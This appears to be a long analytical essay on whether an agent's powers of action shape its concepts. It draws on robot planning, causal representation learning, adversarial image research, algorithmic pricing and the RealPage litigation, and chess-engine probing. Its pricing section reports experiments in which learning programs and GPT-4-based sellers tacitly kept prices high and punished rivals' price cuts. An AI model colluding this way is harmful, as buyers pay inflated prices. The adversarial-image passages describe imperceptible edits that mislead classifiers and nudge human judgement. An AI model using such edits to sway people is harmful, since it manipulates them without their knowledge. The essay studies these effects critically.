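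The researchers then told the robot to move the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard. The robot opened the cooler but left the bottle inside, drove to the cupboard, switched off the lamp and opened the door. It then went back for the bottle. The planner found this sequence in five milliseconds.

The robot had no symbol for "bottle in the cupboard" and didn't need one, because the bottle could only be in the cooler, the gripper or the cupboard, and the robot had symbols for the first two. It also learned a few things that were false. For example, an error in compressing one recording left it with a rule that driving to the cupboard had about a 4 per cent chance of flipping the light switch.

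The researchers had put human categories into the robot's skills, so the familiar look of these symbols is not good evidence for the convergence hypothesis. They wrote a routine for opening the cupboard and placed a visual marker by the handle so that the routine could find it. Any robot that plans with this routine has to distinguish an open cupboard from a closed one. A fairer test would use a robot that had developed its own skills, which Konidaris and colleagues regard as a possible next step.

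### Effects on objects and differences in sensing

The same idea can produce categories of objects. Konidaris and colleagues describe a robot built by Emre Ugur and Justus Piater that tried a set of movements on various objects and sorted the resulting changes into kinds. It then grouped objects if the movements had the same kinds of effect on them. A similar robot that could only push things might group a ball with a can lying on its side, since both roll. If it learned to stand objects on end, it would have to separate them. The researchers still had to pick out the objects and choose which features to measure, so the robot did not form its categories from actions alone. Konidaris and colleagues add that the resulting symbols may not be adequate for planning.

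A robot's sensing also affects its symbols, even when its skills stay the same. *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2019) describes a robot that moves around a building by going clockwise, anticlockwise, inward or outward. If it learns from map coordinates, its symbols are regions of that particular building. If it learns from its own view of the nearby walls and windows, it gets just three symbols: a dead end, a junction with a wall and a junction with a window. The robot can reuse these three symbols in another building.

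However, the three symbols are not enough for planning. All the dead ends look alike, so going inward from a dead end seems to lead to either kind of junction at random. James and colleagues had to add a label for the part of the building the robot was in, which let it again distinguish dead ends that led to different places. The robot's skills therefore still determined which situations it had to tell apart, even though its senses determined how it described them.

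### A colour with no known intervention

In *CITRIS*, Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on interventions it did not choose. The training data were sequences of computer-generated scenes, each showing an object under a coloured spotlight. At every step, there was a one-in-ten chance of an intervention on each property of the scene, such as the object's position, its shape or the hue of the background. The network received labels identifying the targeted properties, but not their new values. CITRIS sorts the network's internal numbers into one group for each labelled property, plus a leftover group for everything the labels don't account for.

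In one experiment, Lippe and colleagues removed the labels that marked when someone had intervened on the background hue, but left the interventions in the data. The network put the background hue in the leftover group and separated the other properties about as accurately as before. When the researchers removed the labels for the spotlight's direction or hue in a simpler set of scenes, the network also put those properties in the leftover group, but it separated the rest slightly less accurately.

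Lippe and colleagues used a version of the video game Pong to test the case in which a variable truly receives no interventions. They intervened on the ball and the paddles but never on the score, and the network put the score in the leftover group too.

These tests come close to comparing two repertoires in one world. In the background experiment, the scenes and the type of network were the same, and only the information about interventions differed. But the design of the method largely determined the outcome. CITRIS ties each group to one label, and Lippe and colleagues had proved that, under their assumptions, anything unaffected by the labelled interventions would end up in the leftover group. The experiments confirm that the method works on complicated images, but they are weaker evidence about what a network would do without this built-in rule.

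The method can also divide a variable that people would treat as one. In another example from Lippe and colleagues, a ball moves inside one of two boxes. An intervention on its horizontal position moves it to the other box but keeps its place relative to the sides. The intervention changes only which box the ball is in, so they call the choice of box the *minimal causal variable*. After training on 100,000 frames, the network represented the choice of box separately and put the ball's position within the box in the leftover group. If the intervention had also changed the position within the box, the minimal causal variable would have been the whole horizontal position.

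A learner in the CITRIS setting generally can't separate two properties if interventions only ever change them together, or if nobody ever intervenes on either. The method of Konidaris and colleagues has a similar limitation, because it combines numbers that respond to exactly the same skills into a single factor. BISCUIT, a 2023 successor to CITRIS, learns from an agent's actions instead of labels, which makes it more suitable for robots.

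### Planning and everything else

The main objection to drawing wider conclusions from these results is that an agent may represent far more than it needs for planning. The theorem gives the distinctions a planner needs but doesn't rule out others. A robot with a camera could represent the colour of the cupboard even if none of its skills depended on colour.

CITRIS supports this objection in part. The network kept the background hue after it lost the labels, because the training required it to preserve enough information to reconstruct each image. The symbolic planner had no such requirement and could discard everything that its skills made irrelevant. The information a system retains therefore depends on what its training rewards. In CITRIS, knowledge of interventions only determined which of the retained properties got their own group.

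An agent can also reason about actions that it cannot perform. *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI* (Cohen, 2022) treats an action as a function from each state of the world to a new state. The change usually happens because an agent has run some routine. In one example, a robot arm places dominoes, removes them or puts barriers between them before pushing one over. An action is a clean intervention on a variable if it replaces the rule that determines that variable and leaves the other rules intact. Putting a barrier in front of one domino changes what makes it fall, but two dominoes further down the line affect each other as before.

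This suggests that a robot could find variables by acting, because actions on different variables give the same result in either order, while a later action on the same variable overwrites an earlier one. Defining actions on full microstates also removes the ambiguity in an instruction such as "lower total cholesterol", although Cohen accepts that such definitions are impractical in most sciences.

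Cohen notes that a model may include actions for which the agent has no routine. For example, people can ask what would happen to the tides if someone removed the Moon. He leaves open which imaginary actions a model should include, but mentions the view that only physically possible ones are of interest. If all agents considered every physically possible action, they would consider the same set, and differences in their powers would no longer give them different categories. That would favour the convergence hypothesis. But an agent with limited memory would probably still give priority to actions it could take, or that others might take against it.

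Newer planning systems can also get their symbols from human language. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes TheoryCoder-2, a system in which a large language model writes the abstract actions and the conditions for using them. The model works from the starting state of a game and a few simple examples from an unrelated problem, such as an action "eat" that turns "not eaten" into "eaten". It receives the list of low-level moves only in the next step, when it writes a program to predict what each move does.

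In a simple labyrinth game, TheoryCoder-2 produced an abstract action for moving on top of something, and reused it in a maze and in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Ahmed and colleagues report that it solved complex tasks on which other language-model agents failed. Konidaris and colleagues had derived symbols from skills, but TheoryCoder-2 produces the symbols first and then uses a search program to look for moves that can carry them out. An abstract action is still useless if no sequence of moves achieves it. Two agents of this kind with different moves might therefore begin with the same human-like symbols and differ only in which ones they could use.

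## Changing images pixel by pixel

The robots moved keys, bottles and doors, which people can move too. Image software, unlike an unaided person, can change a single number in an image without changing the rest. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. A person can move the camera, change the lighting or paint over part of a print, but each of these changes thousands of the numbers at once. If powers of intervention shape categories, a program that works on pixels might group images in ways that people have never needed.

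### The visual cause and the manipulator

Chalupka and colleagues call the variable defined by their causal partition the *visual cause*. In their example of bars, this is whether the image contains a horizontal bar. Another variable, the *spurious correlate*, records whatever else in the image helps predict the viewer's behaviour, such as the vertical bar. They proved that the two variables together predict the behaviour as well as the full image does, and that no summary with less information could.

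Their *manipulator* is a program that tries to change the behaviour with the smallest possible edit. Given an image i and a target value k of the visual cause C, it looks for

M(i, k) = the image closest to i among all images with C = k,

where closeness depends on how much the pixels differ. The program doesn't know C at the start, so it learns by experiment.

1. It trains a neural network to estimate C from images whose effects are already known.
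2. It picks some images and searches for small pixel changes that would move them into another category, according to the network.
3. It shows the edited images to the viewer and records what the viewer does.
4. It adds the results to the training data and starts again.

In a test with a simulated viewer and images of bars, almost 40 per cent of the first edits failed to change the viewer's behaviour. After twenty rounds, about 6 per cent failed. The program had learned to add or remove the horizontal bar and leave the vertical one alone.

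Chalupka and colleagues then used human viewers and handwritten digits. For each digit, a program edited 1,000 images so that they would become that digit or stop being it. Two hundred online workers per round typed the digit they saw, or a question mark, and a majority vote of five workers decided each case. The edits became larger as failures became rarer, because turning a 9 into a 0 means changing whole strokes. The program could change any pixel, but it ended up changing strokes, much as a person with a pencil would, because it was trying to change which digit people saw, and that depends on strokes.

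### Features that predict labels but mean nothing to people

The manipulator's early failures resemble *adversarial examples*, images with small changes designed to make a network misclassify them while people still see the same thing. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these changes work by altering patterns that really do predict the label.

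Suppose a network must tell cats (y = +1) from dogs (y = −1), and let f(x) be the strength of some feature in image x. The feature is *useful* if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is *robustly useful* if the average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to every image. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is *non-robust*. For instance, a faint texture might average +1 in cat pictures and −1 in dog pictures. If an invisible edit can shift it by 3 in either direction, an adversary can change these averages to −2 and +2, so that the texture indicates the wrong animal.

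To test whether such features are enough to learn from, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrongly labelled to people. For example, they slightly edited a picture of a dog until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", although people would still see a dog. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested that network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

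| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small images, ten categories) | Accuracy on a nine-category version of ImageNet (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Edited images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Edited images, new label determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10 per cent. The last row is the most convincing because, if every dog in the training pictures is labelled "cat", a network that relied on visible content would consistently learn the wrong answer and do worse than guessing. The random version is slightly weaker evidence, because Gabriel Goh showed that some visible information can leak into it.

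Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon". Ears are no more useful to a classifier than a texture that predicts the label equally well, and relying on the texture looks like a mistake only by human standards of what counts as a small change. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss these features because their eyesight is too coarse or they can't take in fine patterns spread across a whole image. In that case the difference between people and classifiers would come from human senses and have little to do with powers of action.

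### Tiny edits and human choices

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that changing non-robust features has some effect on human judgement. A non-robust feature is therefore not quite a pure spurious correlate in Chalupka and colleagues' terms, although it looks like one because it predicts the label and changing it seems to leave human judgement alone.

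In the first experiment, 38 people briefly saw images that had been edited to make neural networks misclassify them. People made more errors on these than on images with the same edit applied upside down, by 4 to 9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval). But the edits were fairly large, changing pixels by up to 32 levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and might have caused the errors simply by hiding important parts of the picture.

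Three further experiments, each with about 390 people, used edits of 2 to 16 levels and set no time limit. Each person saw two versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given category.

| The two versions | Question | Choices above the 50% chance level |
|---|---|---|
| A cat edited to seem more cat-like to networks, and one edited to seem less so | Which is more like a cat? | 3 to 5 points |
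| Another object edited towards "cat", and the same object with that edit mirrored | Which is more like a cat? | 5 to 7 points |
| An object edited towards one wrong category, and the same object edited towards another | Which is more like the first category? (or the second, in other trials) | 5 to 7 points |

The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals over all sizes of edit, and cats represent several categories. The comparison between two wrong categories is the most informative, because people chose differently between the same two images when the question changed, which a general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture can't explain. Even edits of 2 levels, under 1 per cent of the scale, had a reliable effect. At that size, people chose in the predicted direction on 52 per cent of trials, while a network not used to design the edits did so on 85.3 per cent.

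*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* cast doubt on earlier claims of this kind. It found that people and networks agreed only weakly on adversarial images, and that agreement fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answers. People had apparently been making educated guesses from colour and other superficial features. Such guessing is harder with a difference of two levels, although some is possible with the larger edits.

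So pixel control seems to reveal small causes of human judgement that people have no word for. Some may be easier to describe than they first appear. People responded more to edits designed with *transformers*, networks that compare distant parts of an image directly, than to edits designed with older *convolutional* networks, which start with small patches and combine them. The transformers' edits tended to follow the edges of objects, and edits with stronger edges affected people slightly more.

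Larger edits can change how most people classify an image. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, designed edits that, if spread evenly, would change each number in the image by about 8 per cent of its range. They designed these edits using a network that had undergone *adversarial training*, in which a program keeps making the most damaging small edits it can find and the network learns to give the original label anyway. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. About 90 per cent did not choose the original animal. When the edit was designed to make the picture look like a particular animal, 60 per cent chose that animal, compared with the 11 per cent expected by chance. Edits of the same size designed using an ordinary network had almost no effect.

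These larger edits move a picture from one familiar category to another in people's eyes, so they are a new way of setting an existing variable. Veerabadran and colleagues' edits are closer to a new variable, because people still call the picture an omelette but find it very slightly more like a cat.

### Power over pixels, or training?

An ordinary image classifier learns from fixed, labeled photographs and never changes a pixel itself. Researchers edit pixels only afterwards, to find out what it has learned. The classifier's non-robust features therefore can't come from a power to change images, which is a serious problem for using adversarial examples as evidence for the repertoire hypothesis.

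Training that includes pixel edits tends to bring networks closer to people. Gaziv and colleagues' results are one sign of this, and *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) is another. It found that people could recognise more of the images a network treats as equivalent when the network had gone through adversarial training.

This is probably because adversarial training builds in a human judgement that a small edit never changes the correct label. The network learns about many interventions, but the outcome attached to each one is the label a person would give the picture, as it was for the digit manipulator. So the interventions do shape the network's categories, by pushing them towards the human ones.

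The repertoire hypothesis is more plausible when the outcome is finer than a label. Suppose a company wants to influence which of two pictures people choose. If it can control individual pixels, it has a reason to distinguish two versions of a photograph that look the same to everybody, because people choose one of them 52 per cent of the time. Over a million choices, that is about 20,000 more than chance would give. A photographer who can't produce the difference has little reason to distinguish them. The company can still do everything the photographer can, so its new categories would lie inside the old ones, as the proof about nested repertoires requires. Veerabadran and colleagues worry about edits that make a politician look more trustworthy, but did not test any.

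What a network is trained to do also matters. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, trained networks in several ways on images containing only non-robust features. On one set of small photographs, a network that learned from labels kept about 65 per cent of its normal accuracy, while a *diffusion model*, which learns to restore noisy images, kept only 14 per cent. With robust features alone, both kept more than 85 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one type of training and not generally useful. But they had extracted those features from networks that learned from labels, which biased the test in favour of that type of training. A diffusion model might have its own shortcuts, and Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples designed for one type of training rarely work on another.

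Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) give a reason to suspect this in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*. They compared a network trained on labelled photographs with seven of the same design trained on the same photographs without labels. Under attack, the network trained with labels lost 55 per cent of its ImageNet accuracy, and the others lost between 46 and 57 per cent. Training without labels helped some networks a little, but all of them remained fragile.

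Veerabadran and colleagues list other differences that may explain why networks react so much more strongly than people. Networks learn from poorer data and usually for a single task, they have at best an implicit representation of three-dimensional objects, and most of them lack the feedback connections of the visual cortex. None of these differences is a power over pixels, but the difference in data might still involve powers of action, since people learn to see while walking around things and picking them up, which a classifier can't do. If that experience teaches people to ignore faint textures, the important difference in repertoire is people's ability to move around and handle objects.

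### Newer vision models

Recent tests still find large differences between image models and people, though they have mostly covered classifiers and similar systems, not the large multimodal models now in wide use. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network assigned over 90 per cent confidence to a category such as "cat". The results usually still looked like noise. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which the images a network confidently places in one category vary. For CIFAR-10, where an image is a list of 3,072 numbers, this was about 3,060 for an ordinary network and about 250 for the most robust ones. For real photographs of a single category, it was about 10. CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions, had equally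 vast categories for real captions and for a string of gibberish.

The comparison with photographs probably exaggerates the gap, because the human category is much larger than the set of natural cat photographs. People would also recognise drawings of cats, and cat photographs with faint noise added in any direction. But nobody would call the noise images cats, and only a few categories in the most robust networks produced recognisable animals.

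Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether adversarial training is enough to give a network human categories in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, on each of which a pair of adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one classifier labelled a picture a lion and the other labelled it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four classifiers involved matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, while the majority view of other people matched those choices about 86 per cent of the time.

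Exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with the viewer on each picture, so the average for the classifiers had to be 50 per cent. The meaningful result is that none of the four did clearly better than the others. Seventeen other robust classifiers provide a fairer test because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. The more robust of these classifiers agreed with people no better than the rest. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls only how a network labels images very close to real photographs, and gives no direct guidance about where a category should end farther away from them.

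The seventeen classifiers also agreed with one another only 67.2 per cent of the time, so they don't seem to share a single non-human way of dividing up these pictures. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), however, found that nine adversarially trained networks had converged on similar representations despite their different designs, though these representations still differed from activity in the visual cortex of macaques. The two findings can both be right, since Reznik and colleagues chose their pictures to make robust networks disagree, and such pictures can reveal differences that don't show up with ordinary photographs.

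## Pricing algorithms and the legal idea of an agreement

Unlike an image classifier, a pricing program can learn by acting. It sets a price, records what sells and sets another. It can also check rivals' prices all day and change its own within minutes, which a shop manager could do for only a few products. Competition law forbids rival sellers to agree on prices but generally lets each charge a high price independently. The ban on agreements covered much of the harm while people set prices, because rivals usually had to talk to one another to keep prices high. If software removes the need to talk, buyers may pay cartel prices even though nobody has agreed to anything.

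### Why courts look for an agreement

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A prosecutor therefore has to show that sellers agreed; high prices alone aren't enough. *Tacit collusion*, in which sellers keep prices high together without an explicit agreement, is legal, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes.

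Sellers who want to keep prices high must settle on a price, notice when one of them undercuts it, and respond so that undercutting is unprofitable. People find this easier when they have talked first. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of early laboratory experiments in which tacit collusion was common with two human sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more. In some later experiments, groups of three or four did collude tacitly.

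The category "agreement" also fits the actions available to courts, as well as those available to sellers. A judge can order sellers to stop meeting or exchanging price lists. But the legal scholar Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a judge can't sensibly order a seller to ignore how its rivals will react, because any competent seller takes that into account.

Buyers care about how far prices exceed the competitive level, which is a different variable.

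| | Sellers agreed | Sellers did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Prices well above the competitive level | A cartel that works | Two petrol stations that follow each other's increases |
| Prices near the competitive level | A cartel whose members cheat | Ordinary competition |

Agreements and high prices could each occur without the other long before pricing software existed. Looking for agreements was still a good way to find high prices, as long as few sellers could keep prices high without one. That could change if software makes tacit collusion common. Similarly, total cholesterol stops being a reliable guide to heart disease risk once a new drug changes its components in different proportions.

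### Two programs that learned to keep prices high

Calvano and colleagues simulated a market with two sellers, whose products were similar but not identical and cost 1 per unit to make. The competitive price was about 1.47, which is the price each seller would do best to charge in a single round if the other charged it too. A monopolist owning both sellers would charge about 1.92. Each seller's program could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, and it remembered only the two prices from the previous round.

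The programs used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total future profit it could expect if it charged price a after seeing the pair of prices s. With 225 possible pairs and 15 possible prices, the table had 3,375 entries. After each round, the program updated one of them:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)].

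π is the profit the program has just earned, s′ is the new pair of prices, and the maximum is over all the prices a′ it could charge next. The learning rate α sets how quickly new evidence replaces old. The discount factor δ (0.95) sets how much the next round's profit counts compared with this one's. The programs chose prices at random at first and gradually shifted to the price with the highest estimate. They started with no information about the market and could not send messages.

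To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues used the *profit gain*:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Δ is 0 under full competition and 1 when the two sellers together earn as much as a monopolist. Across a wide range of learning settings, Δ ended up between 0.70 and 0.90. It averaged 0.85 in the main experiment, which had 1,000 sessions.

The programs might have kept prices high only because they had not learned that undercutting was profitable. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round and then let it set its own prices again. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program typically responded by cutting its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, however large the first cut had been. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first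 program's discounted profits by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Economists call a retaliatory price cut like this a punishment, and many use the word "collusion" only for high prices that depend on one.

The programs' profit gain depended on their memory of past prices and on δ, the weight given to future profits. Without memory, they could not punish, and the gain was only slightly more than the coarse list of prices alone would produce. When δ was only 0.35, the gain fell to 0.16.

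### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 in charge of each seller in almost the same market. They told each model in plain English to maximise long-run profit. Each could see the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits. It could leave notes for itself, but could communicate with its rival only through prices. Each run lasted 300 rounds.

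The experiment compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first repeated that the model should do nothing to undermine profitability. The second suggested trying risky or aggressive options and mentioned that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. With the first version, profits were close to those of a monopolist, and prices sometimes went above the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was about 1.69. The reminder about sales gave the models no new information, since under either version they always answered yes when asked whether a seller who undercuts its competitor usually sells more.

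The notes help explain the difference. Models given the first wording wrote more often about avoiding price wars. Fish and colleagues then returned to early rounds of finished runs, replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set a price again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039, compared with a monopoly markup of 0.92. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. The researchers also erased the model's other notes, but that can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

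The evidence of punishment is weaker than it is for Q-learning. For each 1.00 that its rival had cut in the previous round, a model cut its own price by about 0.10 with the first wording and by only 0.02 with the second.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first wording of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit corresponds to a profit gain of about 0.43 on Calvano and colleagues' measure. GPT-5.2 was less successful at collusion than GPT-4 with the same instructions, but its prices were still well above the competitive level.

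Neither experiment shows a machine forming a new economic concept, though both kinds of system kept prices high. The Q-learning programs used a table of numbers that treated each pair of prices as a separate situation, so they formed no categories. The language models planned in familiar human business terms such as "price war", and changing those words changed their prices.

### Speed, monitoring and optimisation

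The Q-learning programs had no special powers over prices. They set prices simultaneously, chose from a short list and saw what their rival had just charged, all of which a patient person could do. The experiment therefore mainly shows what optimisation can achieve with memory and enough practice. Giving the programs 100 possible prices instead of 15 reduced the profit gain to 0.70, though partly because they had a much larger table to fill in with the same amount of exploration.

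People can also learn to collude tacitly. In 2019, the economists David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos described how petrol stations in Perth, Australia, began coordinating their price increases by following a leading chain. Fish and colleagues cite a survey in which managers with strong cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills overestimated the profit from undercutting. Good reasoners may therefore arrive at high prices whether or not they use software.

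Faster monitoring can keep prices high even if nobody reasons any better than before. Suppose two sellers each earn 100 a day at a high price. A seller who undercuts the other earns 140 a day until the other responds, and then both earn 70 a day for a week. That week costs the undercutter 210 compared with keeping the high price. If the rival takes ten days to respond, the undercutter first gains 400, so the cut is profitable. If the rival's software responds within a day, the gain is at most 40, and the cut loses money.

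Field studies fit this account but don't isolate the effect of speed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software but not after only one did. It also cites a study by Brown and MacKay, which found that prices can rise for all sellers when only some have faster technology. One reason is that a slow seller gains little from a price cut that a faster rival will immediately match.

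Software also lets a seller give thousands of products the same attention. A study that Calvano and colleagues cite found that, by 2015, more than a third of the vendors of about 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing. Tacit collusion that people could manage for one product, such as petrol, might then extend to a whole catalogue. The simulations did not test this because each seller had only one product.

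### Would it happen in real markets?

The Q-learning programs learn slowly, which is a serious objection to the results. At the midpoint of the settings tested, they took about 850,000 rounds to settle, or more than a year and a half at one price a minute. They would also make many costly random choices while learning. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise much earlier and that firms could train their programs in simulations first. But when they paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The programs then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Experiments with language models answer the objection better, since the models were setting high prices within 300 rounds without any training on the market.

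The simulated markets were also very simple. Calvano and colleagues varied their market in several ways and found that collusion weakened but did not disappear.

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| Two sellers, with large random changes in demand | 0.70 |
| A seller that enters and leaves at random | Less than 0.60 |

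They tested these complications one at a time, but a real market may have all of them at once. Competition between programs could also undermine collusion. When Fish and colleagues gave the two sellers differently worded instructions, the seller whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. A firm that noticed this would have a reason to change its instructions. But both sellers still charged more than the competitive price.

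Some high prices may not involve punishment. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) describes a 2025 result in which one seller uses a "no-regret" program, which in the long run does about as well as the best single fixed price would have done. The other seller looks for its most profitable response. Prices end up above the competitive level even though neither seller needs to threaten the other. Buyers would still pay more, but a legal test for punishment would not cover this case.

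Evidence from actual firms is growing. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and others, which found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But these firms may differ from others in ways that also raise markups, and the software could raise markups without collusion by being better at finding customers who will pay more.

### RealPage and the shared program

The best-known American case concerns software that many competitors shared. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), landlords gave RealPage daily non-public information about their leases, and the software used it to recommend rents to competing landlords. The department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025, including Willow Bridge, which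 manages more than 240,000 homes.

The department had to fit this into the category of agreement. It alleged that landlords broke the law by sharing sensitive information through RealPage. It also alleged that each landlord, by adopting the software and understanding its likely effect, had agreed with RealPage to align its prices. On this view, each landlord's contract with the same supplier can provide the agreement, even if the landlords never talk to one another.

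The RealPage settlement that the Justice Department proposed in November 2025 makes distinctions that a court would not have needed for a cartel whose members agreed on prices in person. The software may no longer use competitors' non-public information when it sets rents. RealPage may train its models on such information only if it is at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. The company must also remove or redesign features that limited price decreases, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

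MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval of the settlement in May, and by July the Justice Department was referring to the judgment as entered. That month, the department proposed a separate settlement with Willow Bridge that would let the government inspect the company's pricing code. Some states are still pursuing RealPage, and in September 2026 they argued that the federal settlement had not ended their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

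Renters brought a separate case in Tennessee. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and the court had not decided who was right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settlements therefore change what the companies may do but do not establish that using shared software counts as an agreement.

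### California's "common pricing algorithm"

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, added shared pricing programs to the state's competition law. It defines a *common pricing algorithm* as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices or other terms. The law forbids using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also forbids anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person into adopting its recommendations, even if competitors have no agreement. The law makes lawsuits easier to begin, because a plaintiff no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

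The definition is broader than the RealPage settlement in one respect, because it doesn't require the data to be secret. But it would probably not cover two sellers with separate Q-learning programs, because they share no program and see only each other's public prices. Two merchants who independently chose the same language model might be using a common pricing algorithm, but without a conspiracy or coercion they would probably not be breaking the law, and both could have acted in good faith. Fish and colleagues found that ChatGPT answered no when asked if it would help a seller collude.

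Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of the firm's market, which nobody could do with a human manager. An investigator could force a price cut, as Calvano and colleagues did, and see whether the program punishes it. Courts might then be able to prohibit programs that punish price cuts, whether or not anyone had agreed to use them. This category would only partly overlap with "agreement", and it would be useful because regulators, as well as sellers, had gained a new way to intervene.

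## Chess engines: the same moves, partly different concepts

Pricing software differs from a human manager in several ways, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Chess removes one of them, because a program and a person have the same legal moves in every position. If they still form different concepts, the available moves cannot be the cause. The most useful example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games as training data. Its neural network estimates who is likely to win from a position and which moves are promising. A search procedure uses these estimates to explore possible continuations before each move.

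### Human concepts in a self-taught program

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether AlphaZero's neural network had learned concepts that chess players use. They wrote each concept as a function c(x) that gives a number for every position x. Some functions record a simple fact, such as whether a player is in check. Others come from Stockfish 8, a conventional engine whose programmers wrote formulas for ideas such as king safety and *mobility* (how freely the pieces can move).

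For each concept, the researchers trained a *probe*, a simple formula that tries to read the concept off the network's internal numbers. If z(x) is the list of numbers in one layer of the network when it processes position x, the probe needs weights w and a constant b such that

c(x) ≈ w · z(x) + b.

They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, tested them on 30,000 others, and repeated this for all 20 layers at many stages of training. They also fitted probes on the raw board and on an untrained network. Where those probes did badly and the probes on the trained network did well, the trained network must have computed something related to the concept.

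Many human concepts passed this test, including whether a player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. They appeared in a fairly clear order.

| Training steps, out of 1 million | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material (the value of each side's pieces) and space begin to predict the network's evaluation |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to predict it too |
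| About 32,000 | Probes for many concepts quickly become more accurate |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network settles on standard opening moves |
| After 128,000 | The values it gives to the pieces are close to the textbook ones |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, judged games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. He thought that the version trained for 32,000 steps beat the one trained for 16,000 through a better grasp of material, and that the next improvement came mainly from king safety.

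So a learner can acquire these concepts without being taught them. But the agreement favours neither the repertoire hypothesis nor the convergence hypothesis, because AlphaZero and people share both the rules of the game and the moves. The agreement is also incomplete. Probes for several pawn concepts failed, and the probe for Stockfish's measure of threats became more accurate and then less accurate as AlphaZero grew stronger. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in a different chess network, whose early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy and whose deeper layers did so with only 50 to 65 per cent. The deeper layers may have dropped the human concepts or may encode them in a form that simple probes can't detect.

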